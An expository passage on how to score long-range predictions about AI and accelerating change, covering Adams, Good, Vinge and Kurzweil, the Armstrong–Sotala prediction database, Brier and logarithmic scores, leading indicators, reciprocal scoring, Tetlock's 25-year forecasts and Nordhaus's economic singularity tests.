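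### Observations that would separate the views

Both sides expect more AI agents, so counting agents would not help decide between them. The table compares the plural account with a strong single-system view, in which one system improves itself until it is far ahead of everyone else. Neither side has formally predicted everything in the table, but these expectations follow fairly naturally from the two positions.

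| Observation | Single-system view | Plural account |
|---|---|---|
| One model and a group of different models get equal computing power | The best model does at least as well | The group does better, especially on hard problems |
| A leading system begins to improve itself | Its lead over other systems keeps growing | Other systems and organisations supply many of the important advances |
| People leave a team of humans and machines | Results stay the same or improve | Results get worse on at least some important tasks |

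Kim and colleagues' study does not settle the first comparison, because it did not compare one model with a group of different models. Such a test would have to give both sides the same computing power, or the group could win by using more. The third comparison would also support Levy if the people helped by contributing different opinions, but it would not be evidence about collective intelligence either way if they helped only because the law required a human signature.

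On the social-technology view, large models mainly reorganise what people have recorded, so they should continue to do poorly in situations that are rare or absent in those records, even as developers make them larger. Someone who regards the models as developing agents would instead expect them to improve by acting, observing the results and trying again. Researchers could test these predictions by giving models a task that people have never documented, along with tools and time to practise. Steady improvement without human examples would be strong evidence against the view that models only retrieve and rearrange existing culture.

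## Scoring predictions whose dates have passed

Comparing one model fairly with a group of models would take a new experiment, but graders can already check some older predictions about machine intelligence and accelerating change because their dates have passed. Agreeing on a grade is hard, though. Published scores for the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions range from 7% to 94%.

### How to grade an old prediction

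*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) proposed rules for assessing predictions about AI. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) applied similar rules to five well-known cases.

A grader first has to establish the exact wording of a prediction from what its author wrote at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus suggested that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, but he later said he had never claimed that AI's goals were impossible. Armstrong and colleagues graded the 1965 text and disregarded the later statement, because people often misremember their own predictions in their favour.

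The grader also has to decide what would count as success, preferably before looking at the outcome. Kurzweil's prediction that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 needs little interpretation, although versions of that test vary in difficulty. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and the grader would have to study his paper closely to decide what would count as one.

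Hindsight distorts how people grade predictions, because outcomes look obvious once they are known. In 1955, the organisers of the Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name, proposed that ten people study the subject for two months. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Armstrong and colleagues argue that this prediction, which now looks absurdly optimistic, would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time, because some of the organisers had built working machines and computers could already do mathematics that took people great skill. Nobody yet knew that ordinary language would be harder for a computer than mathematics. This context affects how much blame the organisers deserve, though it doesn't make their prediction correct.

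A percentage of correct predictions means little without a baseline to compare it with, such as the score from assuming that nothing changes. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. In a review of futurists' records, the software engineer Dan Luu explains that Caplan mostly bets against people who have made extreme claims. This shows good judgement, but a forecaster who uses this method can't predict a large change until it has become very likely. Conversely, if only one in ten proposed changes usually happens, a forecaster whose proposed changes happen 40% of the time is doing very well.

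### Adams's limit to thought

In 1909 Henry Adams added dates to his "Law of Acceleration" of 1904. His essay *The Rule of Phase Applied to History*, which appears in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, compares human thought to a substance that changes phase, as ice becomes water and then steam. Adams supposed that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the previous one.

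He dated a mechanical phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. By his rule, the religious phase before it had lasted 300², or 90,000, years. The electric phase after it would end in 1917, after √300 years, which he gave as about 17.5. An "ethereal" phase of about four years would then bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the next two would take 20 years and about 4.5 years, so the limit would come in about 2025.

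Fisher and Severini summarise Adams as predicting that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by or before 2025. A grader who relied on their summary would miss Adams's main date and score him against one about a century later.

Adams was also vague about what people would observe at the limit. In his view, thought might stop moving for an indefinitely long period, but if people went on gaining control over nature, the result might be as surprising as water turning to vapour. Since either stagnation or an explosion could count as success, the prediction has no clear test. The plainest reading is that thought would run out of new forms in 1921. That was clearly wrong, because quantum mechanics, molecular biology and computer science all came later.

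Adams's date of 2025 fell in the middle of an AI boom, but this apparent near miss is a coincidence. His use of the square root makes his dates depend on the unit of time, and nothing in his theory favours years over other units. If he had counted in centuries, the mechanical phase would have lasted 3 units and the electric phase √3 units, or 173 years, and thought would reach its limit in about 2205. If he had counted in months, the phases would have lasted 3,600, 60 and about 8 units, which puts the limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

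Adams's claim about the past is easier to use. He estimated that society's power had doubled ten times in the nineteenth century, which is about 7% growth a year. World output, a rough substitute for his measure, grew by only 4 to 5% a year between 1950 and 1970 and more slowly afterwards. But Adams allowed for failure in advance by writing that if one set of values did not fit the facts, the physicist should try another.

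### Good and Vinge

I. J. Good made two predictions in 1965 that need to be scored separately. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he thought such a machine would cause an intelligence explosion. Nobody had built a machine that met his definition by the end of 2000, so the first prediction failed. The second remains untested because it depends on such a machine being built.

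Good gave only a probability, so the failure is mild. The Brier score, a common scoring rule, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Good meant 55%, he scores 0.55², or about 0.30. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and a skeptic who said 10% scores 0.01. The skeptic did far better, but a single outcome cannot show whether 55% was a reasonable estimate in 1965.

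In 1993, Vernor Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, so his prediction is still open. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, but almost every skeptic would have agreed with that and disputed only the later date.

Vinge's prediction also needs an agreed test before 2030. Present systems don't meet Good's definition, which requires a machine to outdo people at every intellectual activity, because their abilities are uneven. But if outdoing most experts at many tasks is enough, some people would say Vinge has already been proved right. Sam Altman and Elon Musk declared in 2026 that the singularity had begun, so a grader who waits until 2030 to choose a definition will be under pressure from people who have already settled on one.

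### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil proposed the law of accelerating returns in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It holds that evolving systems, including technology, tend to change at an exponentially increasing rate because each advance helps to produce the next. When one technology reaches its limits, another takes over. For computing, the law amounts to two equations, which in simplified form are

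V = a × W

dW/dt = b × N × V

Here V is computing power per unit of cost, W is knowledge of how to build computers, N is spending on computing, and a and b are constants. Better knowledge produces better computers, which help people gain knowledge faster. Combining the equations gives the growth rate of knowledge:

(dW/dt)/W = a × b × N

If spending stays constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending also grows exponentially, the growth rate itself rises, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth. For example, if spending doubles every ten years and computing power at first doubles every two years, the doubling time for computing power falls to one year after ten years and to six months after twenty. Kurzweil predicts a singularity in the mid-2040s, which, according to Fisher and Severini, he characterises as the merging of human and artificial intelligence.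 His formula does not break down at that date, because double exponential growth, unlike hyperbolic growth, never reaches infinity at a finite date.

If spending counts as research effort, the equations match the research equation with λ = 1 and β = 0, so they leave out duplicated work and rising difficulty. The speed argument's four-year countdown left them out too.

Kurzweil also applied the law to the evolution of life and the whole history of technology. Armstrong and colleagues tested this broader version by imagining small changes to history. Meteor impacts could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have brought down European states before the Renaissance. If such accidents can change the pace so much, a general law cannot determine it. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that the broad law is almost certainly wrong, and raised the same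 objection to Robin Hanson's growth modes. The narrower claim about computing holds up better, because it is hard to think of small changes to recent history that would have stopped the exponential trend.

The check depends on the grader's view of history, so it exposes an assumption more than it refutes a model. Kurzweil's claims about life expectancy provide a more direct test. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within a decade. Luu estimates that the actual annual increase was then about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016, Kurzweil had moved the predicted date for passing one year per year from 2011 to 2029.

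### Four scores for one forecaster

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains many predictions for 2009. Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to assess them in random order. The volunteers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011. To avoid giving credit for clever reinterpretations, they also had to consider whether the prediction would have been useful to someone making plans in 1999.

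The volunteers made 531 assessments, or about three per statement. They rated 27% true, 15% weakly true, 14% weakly false and 32% false, and could not classify the other 11%. The published success rate of 42% combines the true and weakly true ratings. Excluding the unclassified assessments would raise it to about 48%, and counting only the true ratings would lower it to 27%. A separate group of volunteers graded more harshly, but that exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

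| Grader | Predictions | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong and colleagues' nine volunteers | 172 statements | 42% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

Deadlines explain little of the gap between the scores. Twelve of the 127 successes in Kurzweil's longer list were a year or two late, but without them his score is still 78%, and the volunteers also allowed two extra years. How graders interpret the predictions matters more. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would harvest unused computers on the internet to create virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A generous grader could accept any large network of volunteers' computers, while a strict one would require the stated capacity and an agreed estimate of what the brain can do. Luu checked the same list that a supporter had cited for the 86% figure,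 so those two scores don't differ because they cover different predictions.

The volunteers' score deserves the most weight because several people produced it under published instructions. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive for predictions that were often quite specific. They may be right, but the score has no proper baseline because nobody asked another engineer in 1999 to judge the same 172 statements. Armstrong and colleagues also conclude that Kurzweil's self-assessment shows he uses feedback poorly, and that his model of computing trends deserves more trust than his personal judgement. Luu criticises Kurzweil more harshly for continuing to use the same method after most of his earlier testable predictions had failed.

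### A database of AI predictions

Studying one famous forecaster risks choosing someone unusually good or bad. Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled at the Singularity Institute. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities.

Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a group of experts. He used dates unchanged even when forecasters had predicted something slightly below or far above human ability. He also had to decide whether phrases such as "during this century" described a range or a deadline.

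The predicted dates had a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding seven that fell after 2100. We can therefore partly score the forecasts before anyone knows the correct year. Whatever it turns out to be, their root-mean-square error, an average that gives large errors extra weight, must be at least 26 years. Forecasters who disagree that much cannot all have useful knowledge of the date.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested Kevin Kelly's suggestion that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since roughly a third of the predictions put it 16 to 25 years ahead. A forecaster who chooses such a date can claim to be working on something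 important with little risk of being proved wrong before retirement.

Armstrong and Sotala's most widely noticed conclusion was that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), of the research project AI Impacts, reported in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data did not identify experts, but one column recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", as opposed to a model or an argument. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently read that column as a list of experts. This could misclassify an expert who gave reasons as a non-expert, or a journalist who relied on experts as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and three others appeared in both groups.

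Sotala (2016), in his own post called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and credited the decision to publish the data for its discovery. The 2014 follow-up had already repeated the mistaken finding. Armstrong then compared four groups of forecasters, and Grace published the results:

| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
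| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups seem to differ, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. The differences don't show which group is more accurate. People have more reason to work on general AI if they expect it soon, so those who work on it could have been optimistic before they became experts.

The error does not affect the wide spread of dates or the test of Kelly's idea. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions that had already failed looked much like the rest, and suggested that newer predictions might share their faults. This comparison is weak for a different reason. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes a 1990 forecast for 2050. A newer prediction can also resemble a failed one and still be right. If AI arrives in 2035, "in twenty years" was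 wrong in 1960 but right in 2015.

### Predictions without dates

Many influential claims about AI have no date. Armstrong and colleagues divide predictions into four types. The first type, timelines and outcomes, covers predictions of when something will happen, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. Scenarios describe what would follow from a condition, for instance that cheap, easily copied human-level AI would cause mass unemployment. Plans are claims that a particular method would work, such as scanning a human brain and simulating it. The fourth type, issues and metastatements, covers obstacles and general claims about the field, including arguments that AI is impossible.

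Armstrong and colleagues judge a claim without a date by looking for something observable that would be more likely if the claim were true. Dreyfus's 1965 paper, which was fairly easy to assess, predicted that optimism about AI would fade, that good chess programs were still a long way off, and that ambiguity in human language would cause serious trouble. They found him right on these points, often for the right reasons, although he had no technical background in AI. He was wrong to conclude that digital computers offered no direct route to intelligence. By 2014, digital computers could beat everyone at chess and win the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

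The philosopher John Searle's Chinese room argument is a harder case. Searle imagined following written rules to answer questions in Chinese without understanding the language, and argued that a computer running a program would not understand it either. Since he allowed that such a computer might behave exactly like a person, no behaviour could refute him. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless took three predictions from the intuitions behind the argument:

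- Philosophical work on the gap between manipulating symbols and understanding them may help people design better AI.
- Programs that only manipulate symbols with suggestive labels, the dominant approach at the time, will not succeed.
- Other things being equal, a project that uses brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that uses ordinary programming.

They judged the first two correct because researchers had moved away from the symbolic approach. That supports the prediction about symbolic programs, but it does not show that philosophy helped anyone design the alternatives. In 2014 they thought it too early to judge the prediction about brain-like components. It is still hard to judge, because the leading systems use artificial neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain but run on digital chips, so Searle's defenders and critics could both say the result supports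 them.

This method makes more of the literature testable but gives the grader a lot of influence over the result. Graders can extract an extreme version of a claim they oppose, or a version that could hardly fail of one they support. Armstrong and colleagues warn against both and admit that an author may reject the grader's version. Splitting a claim into weaker and stronger versions can help. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to protect themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues found strong support for the claim that this could happen, but thought that showing it very probably would happen required further assumptions.

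### Long-range technology forecasts

Studies of forecasts about technology in general have larger samples, though few cover forecasts for more than ten years ahead. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reviews several of these studies. Albright examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with less than 50% in every other field. He suggested that these forecasts did better because steady trends in the cost and ability of computers were already visible in 1967.

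Fye and colleagues found much lower rates. Technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded 38 to 39% of the time, and those for eleven years or more succeeded only 14% of the time. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted interval, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years and a twenty-year forecast by six.

A smaller study of mental health care began in 1981 with 18 possible developments. Forecasters expected nine to happen within thirty years and the other nine not to, and they were right about 13. Someone guessing by coin toss would get at least 13 right about one time in twenty.

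Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, collected 81 forecasts of military technology for about 2020 from five sources of the 1990s, including a novel. Ten senior army scientists graded the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were partly true. A technology counted as achieved if a developed country had built and tested a working system, sold one or used one experimentally. The average score was 0.76. Kott and Perconti found that 81% of the forecasts were at least half true. Counting only those that scored more than half would lower that share to 73%. The share rose to 89% when they also accepted forecasts that only pointed to a promising area of research.

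Like Albright, they found information technology easier to predict. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

Luu got very different results for well-known futurists from a list on Wikipedia. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made too few testable predictions to score. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote mostly about the next five to ten years of his own industry, scored about 50%. Luu thinks the better forecasters understood their subjects in detail and studied their mistakes, while the futurists applied one or two big ideas to everything. But Luu chose Yegge and the other successful forecasters from memory, which weakens the comparison between the two groups.

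### Why the success rates are not comparable

The studies asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Years ahead | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Up to 10 | The event happened near the predicted year | 38–39% |
| Fye and colleagues | 11 or more | The event happened near the predicted year | 14% |
| Albright, computing and communication | 33 | The forecast for 2000 was right | About 80% |
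| Kott and Perconti | 20–30 | The technology existed by about 2020 | 76% |
| Luu, three futurists | Varied | The specific claim came true | 3–10% |

Suppose someone in 1995 predicted that a technology would arrive in 2020, and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would mark the forecast correct, because the technology existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues would mark it wrong, because their rule required the technology to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027. The same forecast can therefore raise the success rate under the first rule and lower it under the second.

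The researchers also chose forecasts differently. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts for more than twenty years ahead as outliers, whereas Kott and Perconti studied only those. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements and deleted the original authors' caveats, so "possible if research succeeds" became a plain prediction. Their list includes both a forecast that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and a forecast that they would not. These success rates exclude technologies that forecasters failed to mention, so someone who correctly predicted ten minor devices but overlooked the internet would score 100%.

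Vague forecasts do well because graders fill in the missing details after the event. Kaku often wrote that something "may" happen, which stays true whether or not it does. The designer Buckminster Fuller predicted an accounting system that would measure wealth by energy, and some admirers now say he foresaw Bitcoin, because creating bitcoins uses electricity. Luu points out that Fuller also said this wealth could never be lost, which is not true of Bitcoin. Making many predictions also helps a forecaster look accurate, because someone who gets 20 out of 500 right can cite the 20 successes despite a success rate of 4%.

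### From devices to civilisation

A good record of predicting devices is some evidence that a forecaster understands technical trends, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how society will change. Kott and Perconti judged most of their forecasts only by whether a system worked, and deliberately ignored how widely armies used it. A cultural transition requires people to use a technology on an enormous scale, and it also requires changes in who teaches, who invents and which ideas survive.

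The futurists' records show how wide this gap can be. The physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote around 1980 that most of his predecessors had overestimated social and political change and underestimated technology. He tried to correct for this and predicted many space colonies by about 2010. Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock* (1970), expected rapid change to replace bureaucracies with loose, temporary organisations between 1995 and 2020. Some companies did become less hierarchical, but Luu notes that others used new technology to watch their employees more closely, so even someone who had foreseen the technology perfectly could have made Toffler's mistake.

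Forecasts of civilisational change also tend to depend on several things happening together. If a transition needs three independent developments, and each has a 76% chance, the chance of all three is only 44%. This estimate would be too low if the transition could come about in several ways.

The better record of computing forecasts may not carry over to machine intelligence either. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that needs only steady work, which they call grind, from progress that needs new ideas. The falling cost of computing came from the grind of many engineers and was fairly predictable. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will prove a famous conjecture, because a proof would need new ideas. Many forecasters assumed that human-level AI would follow once computers matched the brain in some respect, but few explained why this would need no new ideas.

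A failed date is weak evidence about whether a transition will eventually happen, because people who expect one in 2050 and people who expect none would both have predicted the failure. The years that Adams and Good chose passed without a transition, and population growth slowed decades before von Foerster's date for an infinite population. These failures do count against the methods used to choose the dates, especially when an author kept the method and moved the date.

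## Judging a long-run prediction before its date arrives

Nobody can yet check a forecast that a cultural transition will happen by 2045, but people who have to plan for machine intelligence cannot wait until then to judge it. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), experts scored possible research questions from 1 to 5. They gave 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of all, to the question of how effective long-term AI forecasts can be. The question of how best to validate forecasts, using historical data or near-term progress, got the highest score for importance, 4.62, and 3.84 for feasibility. Only eight or nine experts scored each of these two questions, so the scores are imprecise, but the gap in feasibility is large.

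Hindcasts and old track records use historical data. Researchers also use near-term events, market prices and forecasters' opinions of one another. Each of these substitutes tests something slightly different from the long-run prediction.

### Scores and consistency

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Good's 1965 forecast scored about 0.30.

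Researchers like this rule because it rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster privately believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected score is

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

Any number other than 70% gives her a worse expected score. The score worsens to 0.30 if she says 100% to sound decisive, and to 0.25 if she says 50% to sound cautious.

The Brier score is less useful for rare, extreme events because it barely distinguishes between very low probabilities. If an event happens, someone who gave it 1% scores 0.98 and someone who gave it 0.01% scores almost exactly 1, although the second forecaster was far more confident that it would not happen. The logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event with forecast probability f happens, gives them 4.6 and 9.2. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion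 variables in world politics*, recommend the logarithmic score where society most needs forecasters not to miss a catastrophe. It also suits a cultural transition, which might happen once in a century or never.

Neither rule can grade a forecast for 2045 today, but anyone can check whether a person's forecasts agree with each other. If an event has the same probability f in every period, its probability over T periods is

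1 − (1 − f)^T

A yearly risk of 1% compounds to 63% over a century. Someone who gives a transition a 10% chance in the next five years, and expects the risk to stay the same, should give it a 41% chance over twenty-five. Someone who expects progress to accelerate should usually give a higher figure. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or higher raised it too little for longer periods.

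AI researchers have been less consistent than that. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a 2016 survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median answer gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 45 years. A second question, meant to be logically equivalent, asked when AI would outperform humans at all jobs, and the median answer was 120 years. These cannot both be good estimates of the same date. Consistency is still a weak test, because consistent forecasts can be wrong.

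### Leading indicators

A leading indicator is a near-term observation that is more likely if a long-run prediction is true than if it is false. Suppose a forecaster gives a fast transition a probability of 0.2. She thinks a certain sign has a 0.6 chance of appearing by 2030 if the transition is coming and a 0.2 chance if it is not. Out of 100 possible futures, 20 contain the transition, and the sign appears in 12 of them. The other 80 do not contain it, and the sign appears in 16 of those. If she sees the sign, her new probability should be

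12 / (12 + 16) ≈ 0.43

If 2030 passes without the sign, the transition happens in only 8 of the 72 remaining futures, so her probability should fall to 0.11. Someone who would become more confident if the sign appeared, but no less confident if it didn't, is not using it as a test.

The forecaster has to state both likelihoods before the sign appears. Afterward, a skeptic may decide that the sign had a 50% chance of appearing without a transition, which makes the new probability only 0.23, while an enthusiast may decide that the chance was 5%, which makes it 0.75. Both can use the formula correctly and still disagree as much as before.

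Tetlock and colleagues argue that both sides in the dispute over whether long-range political forecasting is possible can explain away almost any result, because neither has said how much a given result would change its mind. They propose that rival schools negotiate reputational bets in advance and keep public scorecards of who honours them. Transformationalists and skeptics could do the same for AI.

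Several signs can add up to strong evidence. If a second sign has the same likelihoods as the first and is independent of it, seeing both raises the probability from 0.2 to about 0.69. But two tests passed by the same AI model are hardly independent, and treating them as if they were would exaggerate the evidence.

Someone also has to measure any early sign used to judge a long-run prediction. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of the tasks people are paid to do could feasibly be automated. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. The five-year forecast came due in 2023, but no statistical office counts all human tasks and records which ones a machine could do. The survey also asked about specific events, such as whether fully autonomous vehicles would be available by the end of 2021. Those answers are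 much easier to grade, but they mainly test the forecaster, who could be right about vehicles and still be wrong about how civilisation will change.

The likelihoods are guesses, since nobody has seen a transition driven by machines. Stating them shows whether two people disagree about the prior or about what the sign means, though it doesn't make the guesses accurate.

### Conditional questions

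Forecasters can state such an update in advance by giving two conditional probabilities of a transition by 2045, one if the sign appears by 2030 and one if it does not. The forecaster in the example would give 43% and 11%. A forecaster whose two probabilities are nearly equal would learn almost nothing from the sign, so waiting for it would be a waste of effort. Only one of the two conditions can come true, so graders can eventually score only one of the probabilities.

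A difference between the two answers does not show that the sign would cause the transition. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster might believe that mandates save lives and still predict more deaths if the government imposes one, because governments are more likely to act when an outbreak is severe.

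Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose a severe outbreak and a mild one are equally likely, and would kill 500,000 and 100,000 people without a mandate. A mandate cuts deaths by a tenth, and the government imposes one in 80% of severe outbreaks and 20% of mild ones. Expected deaths with a mandate are

0.8 × 450,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 378,000

and without one they are

0.2 × 500,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 180,000

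A forecaster who correctly believes that mandates reduce deaths should therefore expect more than twice as many deaths with a mandate as without one. Similarly, governments may be most likely to restrict AI when it is advancing fastest. Forecasters could then expect a faster transition with restrictions than without them, even if they think restrictions would slow it down.

This matters a great deal to someone choosing a policy, but not to someone who only wants to know whether a sign is informative. Karger and colleagues suggest asking for the probability of the outcome as things stand, and then for its probability if the government adopted the policy immediately and everything else stayed the same. The difference estimates the policy's effect. But the government usually doesn't adopt the policy then, so nobody finds out whether the second answer was right.

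### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues designed reciprocal scoring for questions like this, which have no outcome or will not have one for decades. The organisers recruit people who have forecast well, split them into two separate teams, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to try to answer accurately, the best way to predict its answer is to try to answer accurately too.

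The method could also reward people for agreeing on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Each of these answers is stable, because anyone who gives a different one loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, they can win only by working hard too.

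Private information can also distort forecasts, because a forecaster who has read an obscure report might ignore it if the other team probably hasn't seen it. Large teams that share information reduce this risk. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. That figure is probably too low, since people with similar training tend to read the same things.

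Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with known outcomes. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than a control group that expected neither kind of score. In a second study, skilled forecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 American policies by their expected effect on COVID-19 deaths. Karger and colleagues judge that the recommendations held up well in hindsight.

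The first study is good evidence that people take reciprocal scoring seriously, but weaker evidence that their answers about 2045 would be accurate. The method measures agreement between teams, and teams can share a mistake. If nearly all good forecasters assume that economic growth will stay close to its usual rate, someone who expects explosive growth will earn more by reporting the usual rate, whether or not the others are right.

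The method may be better suited to the more modest task of choosing leading indicators, whose outcomes would then test the choice. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using it to judge which questions are most informative, as well as for long-range scenarios.

### From short-range skill to long-range skill

Forecasters with good short-range records are the obvious people to ask about the distant future, if their skill extends that far. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had a rare chance to test this, because in 1988 and 1997 he had asked specialists and well-educated generalists about events up to 25 years ahead, and by 2022 the outcomes were known.

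The questions concerned things that change slowly. One set asked which of about twenty countries or groups would declare themselves nuclear powers after at least one test explosion. Another asked where national borders would shift or regions would secede. About 12% of the 25-year nuclear questions ended in a change, compared with 23% of the border questions. Tetlock and colleagues chose questions on which skill was possible but not trivial.

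Specialists on nuclear proliferation predicted it more accurately than other forecasters, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057 across the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts. They also beat a formula that always predicted the true average rate of change, a rate nobody could have known at the time. Of their forecasts above 50%, 23% turned out wrong, compared with 45% for the others, so they were not just predicting proliferation more often. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Accuracy fell for both subjects as the forecasts looked further ahead, but errors on borders grew two and a half times as fast.

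Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Only 13 forecasters took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they judged about one country a minute. Their scale allowed nothing between 0 and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. The result refutes the claim that nobody can forecast 25 years ahead. It gives much less reason to trust a forecast of a cultural transition, because such a transition is nearly the opposite of a slow change with a known history.

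The study's questions about nuclear war come closer to that case. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If one had been, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Skeptics about machine intelligence likewise earned good scores for most of the twentieth century because they expected little to happen and little did, which shows little about how they would do if a transition were approaching.

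Luke Muehlhauser had earlier looked for evidence in other people's forecasts, but he reports in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that he could learn little from them. The forecasts had the familiar problems of vague wording and missing baselines. One from 1964 expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", a description that a chess computer might satisfy or fall far short of. The forecasters had also seldom said how confident they were. Someone whose predictions come true half the time has done well if she gave each of them 50%, but badly if she gave each of them 90%. Many forecasters also had little reason to be careful, because nobody had planned to check their work.

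Muehlhauser found slightly more encouraging data in Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project, although most of its questions covered only one to six months. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did little better than chance at choosing the right side of 50%. Superforecasters, the project's best performers, were roughly as accurate a year ahead as they were four months ahead. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their skill fading fairly slowly over longer periods. Because the data stop after one year, they are also compatible with that skill disappearing by the fifth year.

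Short-range skill is therefore a reason to prefer one forecaster to another, but it isn't a measure of how much to trust the better one's long-run predictions. Skill probably carries over best when the same causes operate throughout the period. According to the theory of an intelligence explosion, the causes will change once machines do the research.

### Nordhaus's tests

Economic data offer a test that does not depend on forecasters' skill. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed checking whether the economy was starting to show the changes expected if improvements in computing were about to cause explosive growth. Such growth has to spread beyond computers. The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but computation cannot replace goods such as food, and producing most goods also requires labour, energy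 and materials.

In Nordhaus's account, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace everything else. If it replaces other things easily, people and firms use more and more of whatever is improving fastest, and growth rises. If it does not, the slowly improving parts of the economy hold back the rest. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). In a simple economy that produces information and handicrafts, a change in prices changes relative spending as follows:

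new spending ratio = old spending ratio × (change in relative price)^(1 − σ)

Suppose the price of information relative to handicrafts falls by 75%. If σ is 0.5, spending on information halves relative to spending on handicrafts, because people buy more information but not enough to make up for the lower price. If σ is 1.5, relative spending on information doubles. With σ at 0.5, handicrafts eventually take up almost the whole budget, and overall growth slows to their rate.

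Nordhaus looked for this pattern in American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services from 1929 to 2012. The kinds whose prices fell fastest tended to take a shrinking share of spending, which suggests that σ is below 1 for consumers. This counts against rapid growth driven by what people buy. In his model, however, unlimited growth can come only from production, and only if information and machines can easily replace other inputs.

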